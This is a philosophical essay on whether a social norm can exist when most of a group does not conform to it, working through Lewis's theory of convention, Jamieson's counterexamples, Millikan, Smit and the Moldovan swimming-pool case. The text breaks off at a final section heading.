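# Can a social norm exist when most people do not conform to it?

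## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Social norms are the informal rules of a group or society, such as waiting your turn in a queue or keeping your voice down in a library. No legislature enacts them and no court enforces them, yet most people can list dozens that apply to them. Anthropologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers all study norms but don't agree on what a norm is. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, review recent philosophical accounts and find that some philosophers take norms to be requirements, some rules, and others clusters of attitudes. Part of this disagreement concerns rules that people approve of but don't follow.

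The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes Margaret Gilbert's 1989 example of a social circle that has a convention of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party, even though few people there still send one. We can add that everyone in the circle, if asked, agrees that a guest ought to write, and that most guests forget and feel slightly guilty about it. Is writing the note still a norm in this circle? One natural answer is yes, because otherwise guests would have nothing to feel guilty about. Another, about as natural, is that the circle used to have this norm and now only thinks well of the practice.

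### Rules, conformity and whose norm it is

A rule, as the term is used here, is a requirement that specifies what to do, who is to do it, and in what situation. "Dinner guests send their host a note within the week" is a rule. So is "dinner guests send their host a live goose", though presumably no group has ever adopted it. An existence condition states what must be true of a group for a rule to be its norm. Whether the norm is good, or gives anyone a reason to act, is a separate question.

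People conform to a rule when they do what it requires, for whatever reason. They follow it when they conform because of the rule. A guest who writes to her host because she has bought expensive stationery and wants to use it conforms to the note rule without following it. A whole society can do likewise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) has the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does and which nobody does on account of expecting others to brush theirs. Counting brushers would reveal a practice, meaning general conformity to a rule within a group, but it would not reveal why the practice is there. (Some writers, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart among them, use "practice" more broadly, so that it takes in people's attitudes to the rule as well as their conduct.)

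The population is the group whose norm the rule may or may not be. It can be a tight group, such as a nation or a religious community, or a very loose one. Dietrich and Spiekermann's example of a loose group is the users of London Underground escalators, who stand on the right and tut at those who don't, even though the group's membership changes all the time. The population can also differ from the people the rule addresses. The note rule addresses guests, but hosts have opinions about it too, and some groups have norms they intend for all of humanity.

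If the older members of Gilbert's circle still write faithfully and the younger ones never do, there is a practice of following the rule among the older members but not among the younger ones. We then can't say whether the rule is a norm without specifying which population we mean.

### Four quantities

Describing where a population stands on a rule requires knowing four things: conduct, endorsement, empirical expectations and normative expectations. Conduct is how often people do what the rule requires when it applies. Endorsement is the view that people ought to conform, whether or not the person holding it does so. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do or will do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. Endorsement and normative expectations are easy to confuse because both concern what people ought to do, but endorsement is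 a person's own opinion, while a normative expectation is a belief about other people's opinions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social norms, often only the normative expectation affects behaviour.

The table below gives made-up figures for six dinner-party circles.

| Circle | Notes sent, as a share of those due | Members who think guests ought to write | Members who believe most others write | Members who believe most others think guests ought to write |
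|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| D | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| E | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| F | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Circle A is the textbook case, and B is Gilbert's circle with the details added above: hardly anyone writes, and everybody knows it. In C, each guest who has stopped writing thinks she is the exception. For this to last, suppose that one couple gives all the dinners and is too polite to mention how few notes it receives. In D, people privately think the notes are silly but write them because they suppose their friends would mind if they didn't. In E, people simply like writing notes, much as they like having clean teeth. In F, nearly everyone regrets that the custom has gone and believes that nobody else does.

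Circles B, C and F have the same conduct and the same endorsement, so counting the notes and polling members on whether guests ought to write would not distinguish them. Yet their members are in quite different social situations, or at least believe they are.

Real figures for all four quantities at once are rare, but one survey of drivers comes close. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports answers from 2,699 American drivers in the summer of 2025. Of these drivers, 32% had held a phone and talked on it while driving in the previous 30 days, and 83% supported a law against doing so. When asked about others, 88% said that drivers in their neighbourhood used a phone while driving at least sometimes, and 85% believed that people important to them would disapprove of a driver who held a phone and talked on it.

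This rule has wide approval, but many people break it and nearly everyone sees others breaking it. The survey questions match the four quantities only roughly. Supporting a law is not quite the same as thinking that people ought to act a certain way, since someone can think hand-held calls are wrong and still not want the police involved. The question about neighbours covered any use of a cell phone, while the question about the driver's own conduct covered only holding one and talking. The questions also concern different groups, namely the respondents themselves, their neighbourhood, and "people who are important to you". Drivers may misjudge each other, as 78% of them thought that they drove more safely than other people. But the questions differ too much to measure that error by comparing the 68% who reported no hand-held calls with the 59% who said that their neighbours use phones always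 or almost always.

### Descriptive and injunctive norms

Psychologists draw a related distinction, but their vocabulary can cause confusion. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separate descriptive norms, which are what most others do, from injunctive norms, which are what most others approve or disapprove of. They chose littering for their experiments partly because nearly everyone disapproves of it, so the two kinds of norm conflict in a place full of litter.

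In the first experiment, the researchers tucked a large handbill under the windshield wiper of every car in a hospital parking garage and watched from hiding what 139 returning visitors did with it. There were no bins. The researchers had strewn the floor with wrappers, cups and old handbills for some visitors and cleaned it for the others. In the littered garage 41% dropped the handbill, against 11% in the clean one. The gap was wider when visitors had just seen an accomplice, posing as a passer-by, drop a handbill. Of these visitors, 54% littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% of those who had not seen anyone litter. Presumably the visitors disapproved of littering about equally in all of these conditions. The conditions differed in the evidence of what other people did there and in how much attention visitors paid to it.

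The main effect held up in a 2021 replication described in FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms*, where the state of the place again influenced whether people littered. Cialdini and colleagues also expected a single piece of litter in a clean place to make people litter less, by drawing attention to how clean the rest was, but in the replication even one piece could lead people to litter.

This pair of terms is not enough, for two reasons. First, "descriptive norm" can mean what people do or what they think others do, and "injunctive norm" has the same ambiguity, so circles B and C above would be hard to tell apart. Second, neither term captures the sense of "norm" at issue here. The dirty garage had a descriptive norm of littering, but nobody supposes that drivers there were informally required to litter. If "norm" meant descriptive norm, a norm to which most people don't conform would be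 a contradiction in terms. If it meant injunctive norm, such norms would plainly exist, and the garage would have been one place to find them. Philosophers who disagree about Gilbert's circle disagree instead about what puts an informal requirement in force.

### Four ways for conformity to be missing

"Nobody sends thank-you notes here" can describe several different situations.

People may not follow a norm because the occasion for it has not arisen. If nobody gave a dinner party all winter, nobody sent a note afterwards, but nobody broke the rule of sending one either. People sometimes avoid such occasions deliberately. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the starving Ik hunted alone to avoid sharing their catch and took pains to avoid receiving gifts. If Turnbull was right, an observer would have seen almost no sharing, because the Ik knew what a shared hunt or an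 accepted gift would oblige them to do.

People may break the rule in secret, as when the guest who never wrote to her host blames the post. Secret breaches don't change what everyone else expects, which is how a circle like C can come about. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a norm against voting for extremist parties, where a secret ballot hides every breach. Secrecy also makes breaches harder for researchers to measure. Zhang and Steinbach's 32% is based on what drivers were willing to admit, and they list deliberate misreporting as a possible source of bias.

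Or people may break a norm openly. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center (2015), 89% of American cellphone owners said that they had used their phone during their most recent social gathering, presumably in view of others. Yet 82% of adults said that phone use at gatherings hurts the conversation at least occasionally. This doesn't show that they thought people ought not to do it, and 33% said that phones at least occasionally add to the conversation. When people break a rule in plain view, others soon stop expecting them to keep it, but may still not take the breach as a rejection of the rule. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of the requirement to love one's enemies, which is so hard to meet that failure seems like weakness.

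Finally, people may follow a different rule from the one they state. Suppose every guest in the circle sends a text message the next morning but tells the children that proper thanks are written by hand. No one conforms to the stated rule, but the guests' behavior is still orderly. This can be hard to tell apart from open breach, because a text message might be a lapse from the old rule or an instance of a new one. It would help to know how the others react to a guest who sends nothing. If they are put out by that but never by a text, they probably have a rule that requires thanks but not handwriting.

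### How regular is regular?

Conformity comes in degrees, although the discussion so far has treated it as either present or absent. David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* shaped the later debate, first defined a convention as a regularity to which everyone in the population conforms. He then settled on a version that allows some exceptions, and described a way to measure how far a population meets each part of his definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social norms, nearly everyone will typically follow a well-entrenched norm, while people tolerate more deviance from norms that are new or that they think unimportant. Individuals also differ over how many others must conform before they consider it enough, and there is no agreed percentage.

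"Most people do not conform" is also ambiguous. It can mean that most people have broken the rule at least once, or that people break it on most of the occasions to which it applies. Suppose that each guest goes to twenty dinners and forgets the note one time in ten, at random. Guests write nine notes in ten, so the custom appears to be thriving. But the chance that a particular guest writes all twenty is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so about 88% of guests have broken the rule at least once. Most people will sooner or later break almost any demanding rule, so the hard case must be the second, in which people break the rule on most occasions.

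The driving survey shows why it is important to check which of the two a figure measures. In the previous month, 48% of the drivers had gone 15 miles an hour over the limit on a freeway, but only about 13% said they did so fairly often or regularly. For hand-held calls, the corresponding figures were 32% and 4%. None of these figures measures the share of trips on which drivers broke the rule.

### What the accounts require

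Competing accounts of norms fall into four families, which differ in what they require for a norm to exist. Accounts based on practice require that members of the population regularly conform, and Lewis's account of convention adds that they do so because they expect others to and prefer to do as others do. Accounts based on normative attitudes require that enough members judge conformity obligatory, or are disposed to blame those who don't conform, and that enough of them know this about each other. Accounts based on conditional preferences require that enough members prefer to conform on condition that enough others conform and think they ought to. Accounts based on commitment or communication require that members have jointly committed to the rule, or have made it known to one another that they want it to be obligatory.

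## A treaty its parties ignored: convention as regular conduct

In the Third Hague Convention of 1907, a group of states agreed not to wage war without declaring it first. Dale Jamieson (1975), in *David Lewis On Convention*, used the treaty as a counterexample to Lewis's theory that a convention is a kind of regular conduct. If the treaty was a convention in the ordinary sense, and its parties mostly ignored it, then a convention doesn't have to be regular. Lewis (1976), defending his theory in *Convention: Reply to Jamieson*, called the agreement futile because most of the later wars among its parties were undeclared.

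### Lewis's definition

Lewis's theory starts from coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in more than one way and each does well only if the others do their part. One of his examples is a winding two-lane road. Drivers don't much mind which lane they use, as long as they all choose the same one. The table shows what happens when two drivers meet. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to you and the second is its value to the other driver, with 1 for passing safely and 0 for a collision.

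| | The other driver keeps left | The other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other driver keeps left, you get 1 by keeping left and 0 by keeping right. If she keeps right, the payoffs are reversed. Let p be the chance, as you see it, that she keeps left. Keeping left is worth p on average and keeping right is worth 1 − p, so keeping left is better whenever p is more than a half. Once most drivers keep left, and everyone knows it, each has a reason to do the same. But if most drivers have stopped keeping left, the few who still do have a reason to stop too.

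Game theorists call a combination of actions a Nash equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only his own action. Two drivers are in one if both keep left or both keep right. Lewis wanted something stronger, which he called a coordination equilibrium, where nobody would be better off if any one person, himself or another, acted differently. Smit (2016), in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*, gives the prisoner's dilemma as a contrast. In that game each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither cheated. When both cheat they are in a Nash equilibrium but not a coordination equilibrium, because each would be better off if the other stopped. Two drivers who keep left are in a coordination equilibrium too, because neither would be better off if the other switched sides.

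The definition of 1969 concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population P in some recurrent situation S. In our example R is keeping left and S is meeting another car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R is a convention if the following things are true in every instance of S:

1. Everyone in P keeps to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to keep to it.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
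4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that everyone conform to some other regularity R′, provided that at least all but one conformed to that. Nobody can conform to R and R′ at once.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Clause 1 is about conduct and clause 2 is about empirical expectations. Clause 4 describes a coordination equilibrium. When all but one driver keep left, everyone, including the last driver, wants the last driver to keep left too. Clause 5 makes conventions arbitrary. Everyone eats and sleeps, but neither is a convention, since we couldn't all agree to do something else instead. The definition doesn't include endorsement or normative expectations, so a population could have a Lewis convention without anyone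 thinking that people ought to keep to it.

Lewis's final version, which replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone", doesn't help much with Gilbert's dinner guests. If they send one note in ten and know it, clauses 1 and 2 both fail by a wide margin, and Lewis could say at most that the circle has the convention to a very slight degree.

Lewis made a larger change in 1975, when he replaced clause 4. Under the new clause, expecting others to conform gives everyone a good reason to conform too. Lewis wanted his theory to cover language, where part of the regularity is that people believe what others tell them. Believing is not an action, and people's preferences about their own beliefs probably don't matter much in ordinary conversation, but people can have reasons for believing as well as for acting. Lewis said that his one important revision had no bearing on Jamieson's cases. That seems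 right, because the new clause changes only what keeps a regularity going, and a convention still requires a regularity.

### Jamieson's examples and Lewis's reply

Jamieson gave nine examples, eight of which he thought were conventions by our common concept but not by Lewis's definition. Two of the eight, the Hague treaty and an office's convention of numbering pages in the upper right, fail Lewis's definition because people don't conform to them.

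Lewis answered that neither is a convention. The parties to the treaty did not generally refrain from undeclared war, so they had no convention of refraining from it. Whether they generally refrained depends on what we take the recurrent situation S to be. Most states are not at war with anyone on most days, so if S is any ordinary day, the parties conformed nearly all the time. Lewis evidently counted only the occasions on which they went to war with one another. That is sensible, since the rule is about how to start a war, but it leaves far fewer occasions to count than there are meetings of cars on a road.

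Lewis denied that the two cases are conventions, so he had to explain why people call them that. For the treaty, he first suggested that international lawyers might use the word in a technical sense. Another of his explanations is that the treaty's proper name misleads people, since a proper name need not be an accurate description. The Holy Roman Empire was not an empire, and Lewis imagined a Podunk Municipal Street Railway that had run only buses for years.

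Lewis's other explanation compares the treaty to a pretender to a throne. The pretender's followers call him king in the ordinary sense, in which he isn't king but, they feel, should be. Calling him king in some special sense wouldn't show their loyalty. Other people may call him king out of courtesy or prudence. In the same way, Lewis suggested, the first people to call the treaty a convention hoped that states had begun to refrain from undeclared war. Some may still hope so, and regard the breaches so far as a short run of exceptions to a long-term regularity. Lewis thought this "barely possible", though it is less implausible than it sounds because there have been so few wars to judge by. Others may think it unwise to admit that the cause is lost, or may want to avoid a pointless argument about a word.

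In the office example, nothing has the official title "convention" to mislead anyone, and Lewis doubted that office workers had a technical sense of the word. He thought that someone who says there is a convention of numbering pages in the upper right is engaged in wishful thinking or propaganda. Very likely she hopes that talking as if the convention already existed will make it more likely to catch on.

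Another of Jamieson's examples, the several systems philosophers follow for using quotation marks, leads to a further explanation. Lewis noted that we sometimes use the same word for things that have a status and for candidates for it. We can say that people proposed several solutions to a problem and that only three of them were solutions. So we can call each system of quotation marks a convention, meaning that it is a candidate, even if none has prevailed. Lewis didn't apply this to the treaty or the office rule, which would be a candidate that nobody adopted, but it fits both cases at least as well as the explanation based on hope.

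He also pointed out that "a convention in a population" can mean that almost all its members take part, or only that some of them do. He suggested saying in the second case that the convention exists *within* the population. If the older members of Gilbert's circle still write their notes, expect one another to write, and meet the other clauses, there is a convention within the circle. This gives Lewis a better answer to some cases of low conformity than the story about hope, but it doesn't help when those who conform are scattered and don't take one another into account when they act.

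### Does the reply explain how people talk?

A treaty that its parties ignored is probably still called a "convention" because the word is standard in treaty titles, rather than out of hope or courtesy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists "Geneva Convention" among the everyday uses of the word "convention", alongside party conventions and conventional weapons. A treaty has its title from the day the parties sign it, before any of them can keep or break it. The title is therefore not evidence about whether a convention in Lewis's sense needs conformity, which makes the treaty the weaker of Jamieson's examples, though it is the more striking.

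The office case is harder for Lewis to explain. Suppose that a clerk who retires on Friday tells a newcomer, "The convention here is upper right, but nobody bothers." The clerk isn't hoping for anything and has no reason to spread propaganda. Lewis also allows that we may properly call something a convention because we wish that it were one, think that it might have been one, believe that it used to be one, or pay lip service to the fiction that it is one. Something on this list will probably fit the clerk, but something on it will fit nearly any speaker, and Lewis gives no independent way of telling when a use of the word is derivative. His reply therefore starts to look like a redescription, since it classes the clerk's use as derivative by assuming that the office has no convention, which was the question.

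The comparison with a pretender to the throne doesn't settle the question either. We can tell that a pretender's followers are stretching the word "king" because we know, without asking them, what makes someone a king and who is on the throne. But what makes something a convention is still in dispute. Gilbert could say that her convention of sending thank-you notes is more like a reigning king whom few subjects obey than like a pretender.

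Still, Jamieson proposed no analysis of his own, and the clerk may mean only that the office has a written instruction. Lewis also conceded that his definition doesn't cover every genuine use of the word. He was after the central concept, and his reply shows that a few stray uses don't refute him, but he doesn't separately argue there that conventions need conformity. The better argument for that is that the theory serves to explain how regular conduct can sustain itself without enforcement, and the office has no regular conduct to explain.

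### Conventions as copied patterns

Ruth Millikan denies that a convention requires conformity at all. Her *Language Conventions Made Simple* (2005) describes conventions as patterns that people reproduce and that spread partly because of the weight of precedent, rather than because they work better than the alternatives. In her sense, people reproduce a pattern when they would have acted differently had earlier acts been different. Loosening the lid of a jar in hot water is the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a reproduced pattern that is not a convention. We learn it from our parents, but we keep doing it because it works.

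Most of her examples come from *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, an older paper posted online in 2021. Even if wearing black to a funeral is conventional, Susan does something conventional by wearing it only if her choice goes back to what earlier mourners wore. Raising a hand can be a vote or a request to speak, depending on which earlier hand-raisings it copies. In many circles it is conventional to wear white for tennis, although nobody cares whether you do. A chess player can stop halfway through and play dolls with the pieces. If that is forbidden, etiquette or the tournament rules forbid it, since the rules of chess define only what would count as going on with the game.

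These examples make a good case that conventions don't need enforcement, but a weaker one that they don't need conformity, since plenty of people may wear white for tennis even if nobody minds what they wear. Millikan has a separate argument for the second claim, which Matczak (2022) quotes in *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law*. It concerns conventions in which one person starts a pattern and another completes it, as when a bus passenger asks for a window to be opened and someone opens it. People will keep using such a pattern as long as it succeeds often enough to be worth the trouble. It is worthwhile for a cat to keep pouncing if it catches a mouse one time in ten, and for a beggar to keep asking if one passer-by in ten gives a quarter.

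Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, B the benefit of a success and C the harm of a failure. The pattern is worth using when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. For the beggar p is one tenth, so being given a quarter has to be worth more than nine times the bother of a refusal. If a collision on the road is 999 times as bad as a safe passage is good, driving is worthwhile only when more than 99.9% of meetings go well. This may be why traffic conventions, as Matczak notes, are a possible exception to Millikan's claim. Almost everybody has to conform in Lewis's favourite example, so it would be risky to generalize from it to thank-you notes.

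The examples of the cat and the beggar don't quite match the notes either. The beggar asks every time and the passers-by fail to complete the pattern, whereas most guests in Gilbert's circle never start it. But Millikan can say that the few who still write notes do so because their parents and friends did, and that this copying is enough to make their notes conventional.

Millikan is much less help to Jamieson. She says that some patterns exist only in laws or regulations, and that people never or almost never reproduce them from earlier examples. These are not conventions in the sense she is discussing. The office rule looks like one of these patterns, because if nobody numbers pages in the upper right, nobody is copying anyone who does. The treaty is less clear, because some of the later wars were presumably declared. Governments had declared wars long before 1907, and those that still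 did so may have been copying the old form. Declaring war could then be a convention in Millikan's sense, but not because of the treaty.

Millikan's theory also gives up the prescriptive force that Gilbert wanted conventions to have. According to Matczak, Millikan thinks that conventional rules, if there are any, only describe patterns. So she can agree that writing notes is still a convention in the circle, but the convention gives a guest who forgets no reason to feel guilty. Wearing white for tennis is just as much a convention, and nobody there feels guilty about wearing blue.

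### Knowledge and dispositions

Other critics keep more of Lewis's account and question particular parts of it, such as the requirement that people know what others do. Millikan gives the example of how far apart people stand when they talk. If you stand too close, the other person moves, so you learn the usual distance as a skill, without ever thinking about it. She adds that a whole population could learn to drive on one side of the road in the same way, by avoiding oncoming cars.

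Lewis gave a partial answer when discussing another of Jamieson's examples, eating soup with a spoon. We use spoons out of habit, but we would probably stop if we came to expect everyone else to pour soup into their mouths through funnels. So our expectation that others will use spoons helps sustain the habit, even though we never think about it. This is harder to claim about people who could not state the regularity if asked.

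In 2023 the philosopher M. H. Stotts argued that requiring people to know that they and others conform excludes clear cases of convention, including some central ones about what words mean. Stotts does not use conversational distance as an example, because research has left it uncertain whether those distances are conventional at all. On Stotts's account, an action is conventional in a group when its members widely copy it from one another to achieve some further end, and other ways of achieving that end would have been just as good and as easy to use. A group could therefore have a convention without knowing it, but apparently not while most of its members did something else. The disregarded office rule is not a convention on this account either.

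Smit instead thinks that conventions are rules, and that a convention exists when people are disposed to follow a rule that serves a purpose by coordinating what they do. Suppose two people agree to drive on the left. The convention explains why the first of them to drive keeps left, so it must have existed before anyone conformed to it. Smit argues that a convention could not explain the regularity in their driving if it were itself that regularity.

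Smit also imagines a hundred people who live far apart and seldom drive. They have a convention of keeping left, but five of them come to misremember it and keep right for a long time. When these five meet someone driving on the left, they assume the other driver has it wrong. Lewis would have to say that the convention now exists to a lesser degree, or in a smaller population. Smit finds it more natural to say that all hundred are still party to one convention and that five are getting it wrong.

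On this view a treaty could set up a convention on the day of signing, if the parties really were disposed to keep it. It is less clear what happens once they start to break it. Smit's definition sets aside breaches due to false beliefs and breaches where another goal matters more to the person at the time, as when a driver swerves across the road to miss a pothole. He says such breaches leave the convention intact even if they are quite frequent. But a government that attacks without warning always has some goal that matters more to it than declaring war first. If that excuses the breach, then no record of breaches, however long, could count against the disposition. Smit does accept that when enough people begin to act on a different rule, it may become the new convention, so conduct eventually matters on his view too.

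*Meaningfulness Conventions and Rules* cites the philosopher Southwood for one of the weaker versions of the demand for conformity, in which rules can be in force either because people mostly follow them or because people presume that others mostly do. This version would cover the circle in which every guest who has stopped writing believes she is the only one, but not the office, where everyone can see the page numbers.

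### Rules that are not conventions

Lewis denied that the treaty and the office rule were conventions, but he did not deny that they might be norms of some other kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued that conventions tend to become norms. Once a convention exists, each person can see that others expect him to conform and would prefer him to, and that conforming also suits his own preferences. Other things being equal, he therefore ought to conform, and people will tend to reproach or distrust him if he doesn't. This argument applies only where people already conform, but it describes only one way for a norm to arise.

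Convention may even be the wrong model for a rule like the treaty's. A driver gains nothing by crossing to the other side of the road, but a government may gain a good deal by attacking without warning while others still declare their wars. If so, the parties were in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and clause 4 would fail even if all of them had kept the treaty. Smit's definition of convention also excludes rules requiring cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which he calls moral norms. In that case, full conformity would not have made the treaty's rule a convention, and the lack of it doesn't settle whether the rule was a norm. Lawyers face a similar question about the ban on the use of force, which states also break.

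The office rule is different, because the staff may have most of what a Lewis convention needs. Lewis defines conditional preference as follows: you prefer X to Y on condition Z if you prefer having Z and X together to having Z and Y together. You have this preference now, whether or not Z is true, and it is not a prediction of what you would want if Z came about. Odysseus preferred hearing the Sirens while tied to the mast to hearing them untied, though he knew that once he heard them he would want to be untied.

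So every member of staff could prefer to number pages in the upper right on condition that the others did, while nobody does. Clauses 3 to 5 of Lewis's definition would then hold, but clauses 1 and 2 would fail. Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms builds on conditional preferences of this sort. They would also matter to the staff, who might all be waiting for someone else to go first. If the staff complained whenever a report arrived with its numbers at the foot of the page, while numbering their own the same way, Lewis's definition would imply only that upper-right numbering was not a convention among them.

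## The swimming pool rule: norms as shared attitudes

Suppose that nearly everyone in Moldova thinks it wrong to urinate in a public swimming pool. They disapprove of anyone who does it, consider that disapproval fair, and know that their neighbours think the same. Most of them do it anyway, guiltily and in secret, and each supposes that the other swimmers use the toilet. The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood discuss this imaginary case in *Explaining Norms* (2013) and conclude that the Moldovans have a norm against urinating in the pool, even though most of them break it.

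Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, had already used the case to separate norms from conventions. A convention in Lewis's sense no longer exists once people stop conforming, whatever they still believe about one another. So if the pool rule is still in force, it can't be a convention. The paper also describes a convention without a norm. Some friends have lunch every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn. Each comes because the others will, and another inn or time would have suited them just as well, so they have a convention. But they all loathe social obligations, and they enjoy the lunches only because everyone understands that nobody has to come. They therefore have no norm of turning up, even though they have the regular conduct that the Moldovans lack.

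The Moldovans are in the same position as circle C in the dinner-party table. Their only mistaken belief is about what others do, but that mistake matters a good deal.

### Accounts that require a practice

The case is a problem for any account on which a norm consists partly of conduct. The best known is Hart's, from *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart observed that the members of a group may all drink tea at breakfast without having a rule that they must. Chess players not only move the queen in the same way but also treat that way of moving it as the standard for anyone who plays. They criticise players who depart from it, and admit that such criticism is fair when they receive it. Hart called this attitude acceptance, and held that a social rule requires it as well as regular conduct. Dietrich and Spiekermann quote a postscript to his book, in which he treats social rules as made up of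 acceptance together with "patterns of conduct regularly followed by most members of the group".

Philip Pettit, Raimo Tuomela and Andrei Marmor also require conduct for a norm to exist, but they add different conditions. The table takes Pettit's 1990 account from Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, and the rest from Dietrich and Spiekermann.

| Account | Must members generally conform? | What else must be true |
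|---|---|---|
| Hart | Yes | Members use the conduct as a guide for themselves and as a standard for criticising others |
| Pettit | Yes | Members approve of conformity and disapprove of deviance, and this helps explain how they deal with one another |
| Tuomela | Yes | The group collectively accepts the rule, people conform for the right reasons, they have certain beliefs about each other, and there is some pressure against deviation |
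| Marmor | Yes | It is common knowledge that the group collectively intends what the rule requires, and that this gives members reasons to conform and to enforce it |
| Brennan and colleagues | No | Enough members have the matching normative attitudes, and enough of them know it |

The Moldovans fail the first four accounts because they don't generally conform. They may also fail some of the other requirements, since it is hard to put pressure on offenders whom nobody catches. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that Hart's original text can give the impression that actual criticism is part of a rule, not just a readiness to criticise. On that reading, the Moldovans would also lack enough criticism.

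Whether the case refutes Hart depends on whether his conditions are only sufficient for a rule or also necessary. *Hart’s Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2021) presents conduct and attitude as jointly sufficient. That leaves open whether a rule could exist in some other way, as the Moldovans' rule may. But the postscript seems to make both conditions necessary. If a rule consists of conduct and acceptance together, a population with only one of them doesn't have the rule.

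### Denying that the Moldovans have the norm

A defender of these accounts might say that the Moldovans do conform to their norm and that we have misread it. Perhaps it requires them to disapprove of people who urinate in pools, which they all do. In reply, Southwood and Eriksson imagine that one swimmer is caught in the act and another refuses to condemn her. The rest would mainly blame the first swimmer, and if they blamed the second, it would be because of what the first had done. This seems right, and it applies to Gilbert's circle too, since guests who grumble about missing notes are not following a rule that requires grumbling.

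The defender might instead ask how refraining can be the norm in Moldova when it isn't what people normally do. Southwood and Eriksson point out that "the norm" and "a norm" mean different things in English. Saying that bringing wine is *the* norm at dinners in the Netherlands means that guests usually bring it, while saying that there is *a* norm of bringing wine means that they are supposed to. The Moldovans lack a norm of refraining only in the statistical sense, in which the littered parking garage had a norm of littering.

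Southwood and Eriksson also argue more generally that norms make demands, and that people can fail to meet a demand, so something that disappeared whenever most people failed to meet it would hardly be a demand. This is less persuasive than the swimming pool example. On Hart's account, any member can break a rule, and a good many can break it at once, without the rule lapsing. He rules out only general failure. Southwood and Eriksson say only that there is some temptation to extend the point from individuals to groups, and someone who thinks that norms require conforming conduct has little reason to do so. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the example.

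Gaus (2014), in *Explaining Norms*, a review with the same title as the book, doubts that examples can do this. He would judge an account of norms as we judge a scientific model, by how much it explains and predicts, even if it gets wrong the odd case in which everyone is mistaken about everyone else. The way English speakers use the word "norm" may be a poor guide to the best model. This is sensible advice for building a general theory of how norms guide behaviour. It helps less in explaining a rule that people widely break, since a model that leaves out such rules explains nothing about them.

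### The two conditions

Brennan and colleagues set two conditions for a rule P, which they call a normative principle, to be a norm of a group G. The norm exists when both are met, and not otherwise:

1. Normative attitudes that correspond to P are held by a significant proportion of G's members.
2. A significant proportion of G's members know that the first condition is true.

Another review that shares the book's title, Henderson's *Explaining Norms* (2014), lists the attitudes that count. They include the judgement that people must or mustn't do something, normative expectations, reactive attitudes such as resentment and indignation, dispositions to have any of these, and any attitude that entails one of them. Here "normative expectation" means expecting something *of* someone, as a parent expects honesty of a child, whereas so far it has meant a belief about other people's opinions.

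An attitude corresponds to a rule when it reflects both what the rule requires and how strongly the rule requires it. A swimmer who merely thinks it would be nicer if people got out first has a wish, which is too weak to match a prohibition. Brennan and colleagues don't count desires as normative attitudes, and they invent two more peoples, the Chastians and the Philanthropians, to argue that preferences can't take the place of normative attitudes.

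Neither condition mentions conduct or beliefs about conduct, so dinner-party circles A, B and C all have a norm of writing notes. In each, 90% of members endorse the rule and, we may suppose, know that the others do. Circle D has no such norm, although its members write notes nine times in ten, because only one member in ten thinks that guests ought to write. Some philosophers would take the result for circle D as a reason to give up the first condition, and *Against acceptance theories of social norms* (2025) opposes all theories that make a norm depend on general acceptance. Circle F meets the first condition but fails the second.

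In 2011 Southwood and Eriksson set a stronger second condition, which required common knowledge. The Moldovans had to know that others accepted the rule, know that others knew that they accepted it, and so on. The book requires only that they know that others accept the rule.

The book doesn't say how large a significant proportion must be, and Galoob and Hill (2015), in *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance*, report that it may vary between types of norm. The earlier paper gives a reason for leaving it vague. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, because one Oxford don who sees no need to pass the port to the left can't abolish the norm of passing it. But when a group isn't unanimous, it is often unclear whether a rule is one of its norms, and a precise threshold would give a definite answer where there isn't one.

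Even with a precise threshold, the definition would be loose in another way, because the people who hold the attitude need not be the people who know how common it is. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and that in a population of 100, 60 members condemn urinating in pools and 60 know that this many condemn it. As few as 60 + 60 − 100 = 20 members may do both. In that case, 40 condemn it without knowing that most others do, and another 40 know that most others condemn it but don't do so themselves. By the definition, they all still belong to a population with the norm. That may be acceptable, since the second 40 know what to expect if someone catches them urinating in a pool.

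Galoob and Hill also note that the book doesn't say what it is to have a normative attitude, although it denies that having one must move a person to act. A reader might therefore suspect that the Moldovans don't sincerely accept the rule. Many philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it. But according to Southwood and Eriksson, this view causes trouble only in an extreme version, which holds that people always prefer, all things considered, to do what they think they must. A milder version requires only some desire to conform, which other desires may outweigh. Their example is a beach where everyone condemns nudity but secretly longs for it, and the same answer applies to the swimmers. It would be much harder to believe that a Moldovan had the attitude if he felt no reluctance beforehand and no guilt afterwards.

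### What the norm explains when people break it

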